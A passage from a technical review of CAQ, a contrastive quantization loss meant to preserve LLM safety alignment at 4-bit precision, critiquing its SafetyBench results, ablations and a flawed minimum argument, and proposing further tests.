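4. It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1 within each set.
5. It adjusts the rotations and scaling factors to reduce the loss

*L* = KL(*p*_FT ‖ *p*_Q) on the target set − *α* KL(*p*_PT ‖ *p*_Q) on the contrastive set

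The first term pulls the quantized model towards the aligned one, and the second pushes it away from the pre-trained one. Wee and colleagues set *α* to 0.75 and *k* to 500, out of about 128,000 tokens in LLaMA 3.1's vocabulary. They calibrated on 128 samples from WikiText-2 and used GPTQ for the final rounding.

In the invented example, both sets contain all three words. The loss is −0.30 for version A and −0.45 for version B, so CAQ favors version B, as intended.

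### Results with 4-bit weights and activations

All the experiments used W4A4, a harsher setting than W4A16. The main safety measure was accuracy on SafetyBench, the multiple-choice test.

| Model | SafetyBench, full precision | SafetyBench, OSTQuant | SafetyBench, CAQ | Perplexity, OSTQuant / CAQ | Mean accuracy on 11 tasks, OSTQuant / CAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% | 8.29 / 8.41 | 65.32% / 65.54% |
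| LLaMA 2 7B | 50.0% | 48.9% | 49.7% | 7.28 / 7.56 | 60.17% / 59.05% |
| Qwen2 7B | 69.4% | 66.5% | 66.8% | 8.18 / 8.23 | 67.01% / 66.37% |

On LLaMA 3.1, CAQ recovered about half of the 5.1 points that OSTQuant had lost, with a small rise in perplexity. On Qwen2, it recovered only 0.3 of the 2.9 points lost. Mistral 7B, which had no explicit safety training, scored 57.8% with CAQ and 57.1% with OSTQuant.

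On LLaMA 2 7B, task accuracy fell by 1.1 points, more than the 0.8 points gained on SafetyBench, though Wee and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as negligible. Accuracy on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 49.6% to 43.2%.

The study also included plain GPTQ, which scored 36.6% on SafetyBench with LLaMA 3.1, about the same as random guessing (36.7%). The model's perplexity had risen to 60.8 and its accuracy on ordinary tasks had fallen from 68.0% to 36.5%, so W4A4 had left it unusable for nearly any purpose. This result doesn't show how well GPTQ preserves refusals at W4A16.

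The only test of responses to harmful requests used AdvBench and Qwen2 7B. CAQ had the best combination of low attack success rate and high SafetyBench score among the methods compared. The study shows this in a chart but gives no attack success rates in the text, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

CAQ takes little compute. Optimizing LLaMA 2 7B with it took about 26 minutes on one A100, a data-centre graphics card, compared with about 22 minutes for OSTQuant.

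### How much of the gain comes from the new loss?

The best evidence that the objective matters comes from Wee and colleagues' work on LLaMA 3.1, where they kept the text and the type of transformation the same and changed only the loss.

| Loss | Squared output error | Perplexity | MMLU | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.4374 | 8.37 | 62.21% | 57.2% |
| KL, all tokens | 0.4489 | 8.28 | 62.33% | 58.0% |
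| KL-Top | 0.4568 | 8.29 | 62.78% | 57.5% |
| CAQ | 0.4564 | 8.41 | 62.73% | 60.1% |

The loss that best reproduced the original outputs had the lowest SafetyBench score, which fits the argument that reconstruction error is a poor guide to safety. But the scores for the three ordinary losses differed by less than a point, and the study reports no repeated runs or error bars. With 11,435 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 0.5 points from the choice of questions alone, and variation between calibration draws would add to that.

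The results for different values of *k* suggest that this variation could be considerable:

| *k* | 0 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyBench | 57.5% | 57.0% | 58.4% | 57.4% | 59.1% | 60.1% | 59.7% |

Wee and colleagues write that safety improves consistently as *k* increases to 500, but the score fell at *k* = 5 and again at *k* = 50. With *k* at 500, the scores were also uneven as *α* rose from 0.1 to 1, at 58.6%, 58.7%, 58.1%, 60.1% and 59.0%.

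All five of those scores are higher than KL-Top's 57.5%, so the contrastive term probably helped this model. But their average, 58.9%, is only 0.9 points above the score for ordinary KL over all tokens. The headline figure of 60.1% comes from the best setting, which was chosen using the same benchmark and model as the headline result. The gains of 0.3 to 0.8 points on Qwen2, Mistral and LLaMA 2 7B may be a better guide to what CAQ would do for a new model.

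### SafetyBench and refusals

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2023) built *SafetyBench* from existing datasets, school and safety exams, and questions that ChatGPT wrote and people checked. The test covers seven subjects, including physical health, mental health and privacy. A model that correctly identifies tax evasion as illegal might still explain how to do it.

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes SafetyBench as a test of whether a model understands safety policies, which is separate from whether it refuses under attack. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) cites work showing that models can behave differently when choosing from options than when writing freely, and that the order of the options can affect their choice.

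Zhang and colleagues found that SafetyBench scores correlate with how safely models write, but a correlation across different models may not hold across quantized versions of one model. In the W4A16 comparison described earlier, GPTQ more than halved Llama 3.1 8B's SafetyBench accuracy but barely changed its attack success rate on two sets of English prompts.

The scores by subject also raise doubts about what CAQ preserves. Wee and colleagues say the gains are largest in subjects that alignment training targets directly, such as offensiveness and illegal activities. But on LLaMA 3.1, CAQ scored 1.2 points higher than OSTQuant on offensiveness and 2.8 points higher on illegal activities, compared with 8.4 points higher on privacy and property.

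On LLaMA 2 7B, CAQ's average was within 0.3 points of the full-precision model's, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled:

| Subject, LLaMA 2 7B | Full precision | OSTQuant | CAQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | 48.2% | 51.1% | 58.6% |
| Ethics and morality | 47.9% | 47.1% | 43.3% |

In both subjects, OSTQuant stayed closer to the original. A higher average therefore doesn't mean that CAQ reproduced the aligned model's judgements more faithfully.

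### A loss with no minimum

Wee and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for the contrastive loss. They take a simpler version that covers the whole vocabulary and sets *α* to 1:

*L* = KL(*p*_FT ‖ *p*_Q) − KL(*p*_PT ‖ *p*_Q)

They state that this loss is smallest when the quantized model exactly matches the aligned one. A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show that the claim is false. Let *p*_FT = (0.9, 0.1), *p*_PT = (0.5, 0.5) and *p*_Q = (1 − *e*, *e*). With natural logarithms, the loss becomes

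*L* = 0.368 + 0.4 log(*e* / (1 − *e*))

| *e* | *p*_Q | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1), the same as the aligned model | −0.51 |
| 0.01 | (0.99, 0.01) | −1.47 |
| 0.001 | (0.999, 0.001) | −2.39 |
| 0.0001 | (0.9999, 0.0001) | −3.32 |

As *e* approaches 0, the loss falls without limit. The paper's argument relies on KL divergence never being negative. That gives the first term a lower bound, but the second term is subtracted and can become larger than the first.

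When Wee and colleagues used the full-vocabulary loss on LLaMA 3.1, perplexity rose from 8.35 at *α* = 0.1 to 10.68 at 0.75, then jumped to about 69,000 at 1. At *α* = 1, the loss is a linear function of the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. A linear function has no lowest point, so the optimizer can keep reducing the loss by moving the logits further in the same direction. This probably helps explain the jump. Wee and colleagues attribute it to small gradients from unlikely tokens, which may also contribute.

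A smaller *α* doesn't always solve the problem. In the two-token example, the loss has no minimum for any *α* above 0.2, including 0.75. CAQ's loss, which uses two sets of 500 tokens, stayed stable in the LLaMA 3.1 experiments, with a perplexity of 8.43 even at *α* = 1. But the proof doesn't guarantee this stability for other models.

The missing minimum also matters for over-refusal. In the example with three words, an exact copy of the aligned model has a CAQ loss of −0.52. A model that begins with "Sorry" 75% of the time and "Sure" 5% of the time has a lower loss, −1.09. Unlike GPTQ's objective, CAQ's can therefore favor a model that is more cautious than the original. The study didn't test whether its models refuse harmless requests.

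### Why would Wikipedia text help?

The aligned and pre-trained models differ on an encyclopedia article for many reasons unrelated to refusal. The aligned LLaMA 3.1 predicts WikiText worse than its pre-trained version, with a perplexity of 7.23 compared with 6.14. Many of the tokens in CAQ's contrastive set may reflect the aligned model's style and different level of confidence. CAQ also pushes the quantized model away from the pre-trained model, which is the better predictor of Wikipedia, and this could account for some of CAQ's higher perplexity.

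WikiText could still be useful, because the same weights process encyclopedia articles and harmful requests. If alignment training changed some weights in a way that affects both, transformations that preserve the change on WikiText might also preserve it on harmful requests. But WikiText, like C4, has no chat template, so CAQ never compares the models at the point where a refusal begins.

The experiments don't settle this. Wee and colleagues leave the effect of other calibration datasets to future work. An easy first check would be to count how often words typical of refusals enter the contrastive set on WikiText and on harmful requests. If these words almost never enter the set on WikiText, any benefit for refusals must come indirectly through the shared weights.

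### Comparing the approaches

| | Safety calibration with GPTQ or AWQ | CAQ |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Harmful requests, usually with the model's refusals, plus ordinary text | 128 samples of WikiText-2 |
| Models needed | The aligned model | The aligned model and its pre-trained version |
| Extra computation | Generating a few hundred short responses | About 4 minutes more than OSTQuant for a 7B model |
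| Software | Existing tools that accept custom text | A modified version of OSTQuant |
| Tested settings | No direct test found | W4A4 only |

With CAQ, the team does not have to collect harmful prompts for calibration, check their licences or keep them separate from the test prompts. The team still needs harmful prompts to test the result.

Access to the pre-trained model is the main obstacle. Developers of open models often release it, but a team with only the chat version can't compute the contrastive term. Loading both models at 16 bits takes about 32 GB of memory if each has 8 billion weights, but the software can avoid loading both at once by saving one model's predictions first.

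The choice of pre-trained model also determines which changes CAQ is meant to preserve. If a company accidentally weakens a chat model's refusals by fine-tuning it, and CAQ compares the result with the original pre-trained model, the weakened refusals count as behaviour to preserve. The separation loss from Tan and colleagues is guided by the chat model as it was before that fine-tuning, but it needs harmful prompts.

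For a team that already uses GPTQ or AWQ at W4A16, safety calibration is easier to try because it only requires a different text file. CAQ requires switching to another quantizer, and Wee and colleagues list weight-only quantization and AWQ among the settings still to test. There may also be less to gain at W4A16. Hu and colleagues report that ordinary OSTQuant keeps more than 99.5% of full-precision accuracy when it quantizes only the weights, although they did not report refusals.

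### The missing two-by-two test

A team doesn't have to choose between changing the text and changing the loss, since CAQ can use any calibration text. Testing both changes separately and together would show whether either is enough. The following refusal rates are invented, for a model that refuses 94% of harmful test prompts at full precision:

| Calibration text | KL-Top loss | Contrastive loss |
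|---|---|---|
| Harmless chat | 86% | 89% |
| Harmless chat with 10% harmful requests and refusals | 90% | 91% |

Here the harmful text adds 4 points with the ordinary loss but only 2 with the contrastive loss, which suggests that the two changes partly repair the same damage. A team with these results might well use safety calibration alone, because also using the contrastive loss adds only 1 point.

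If the right-hand column were 87% and 93% instead, the harmful text would add 6 points with the contrastive loss. That would suggest that the loss needs examples of refusals to be effective, and that Wee and colleagues tested it with the wrong text.

All four versions should use the OSTQuant software, the same number of tokens and the same chat template. Calibrating a further pair on WikiText would allow a comparison with the published results. OSTQuant uses the calibration text twice, first to learn the transformations and then to round the weights with GPTQ, so the team should change the text at both stages. If the harmful text helps, changing it at one stage at a time would show which stage is responsible.

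The test should measure refusals and over-refusal at W4A16 as well as W4A4. Five calibration draws for each of the four versions would give 20 models at each setting. At the speeds reported for LLaMA 2 7B, optimizing 20 models would take about eight hours on a single A100.
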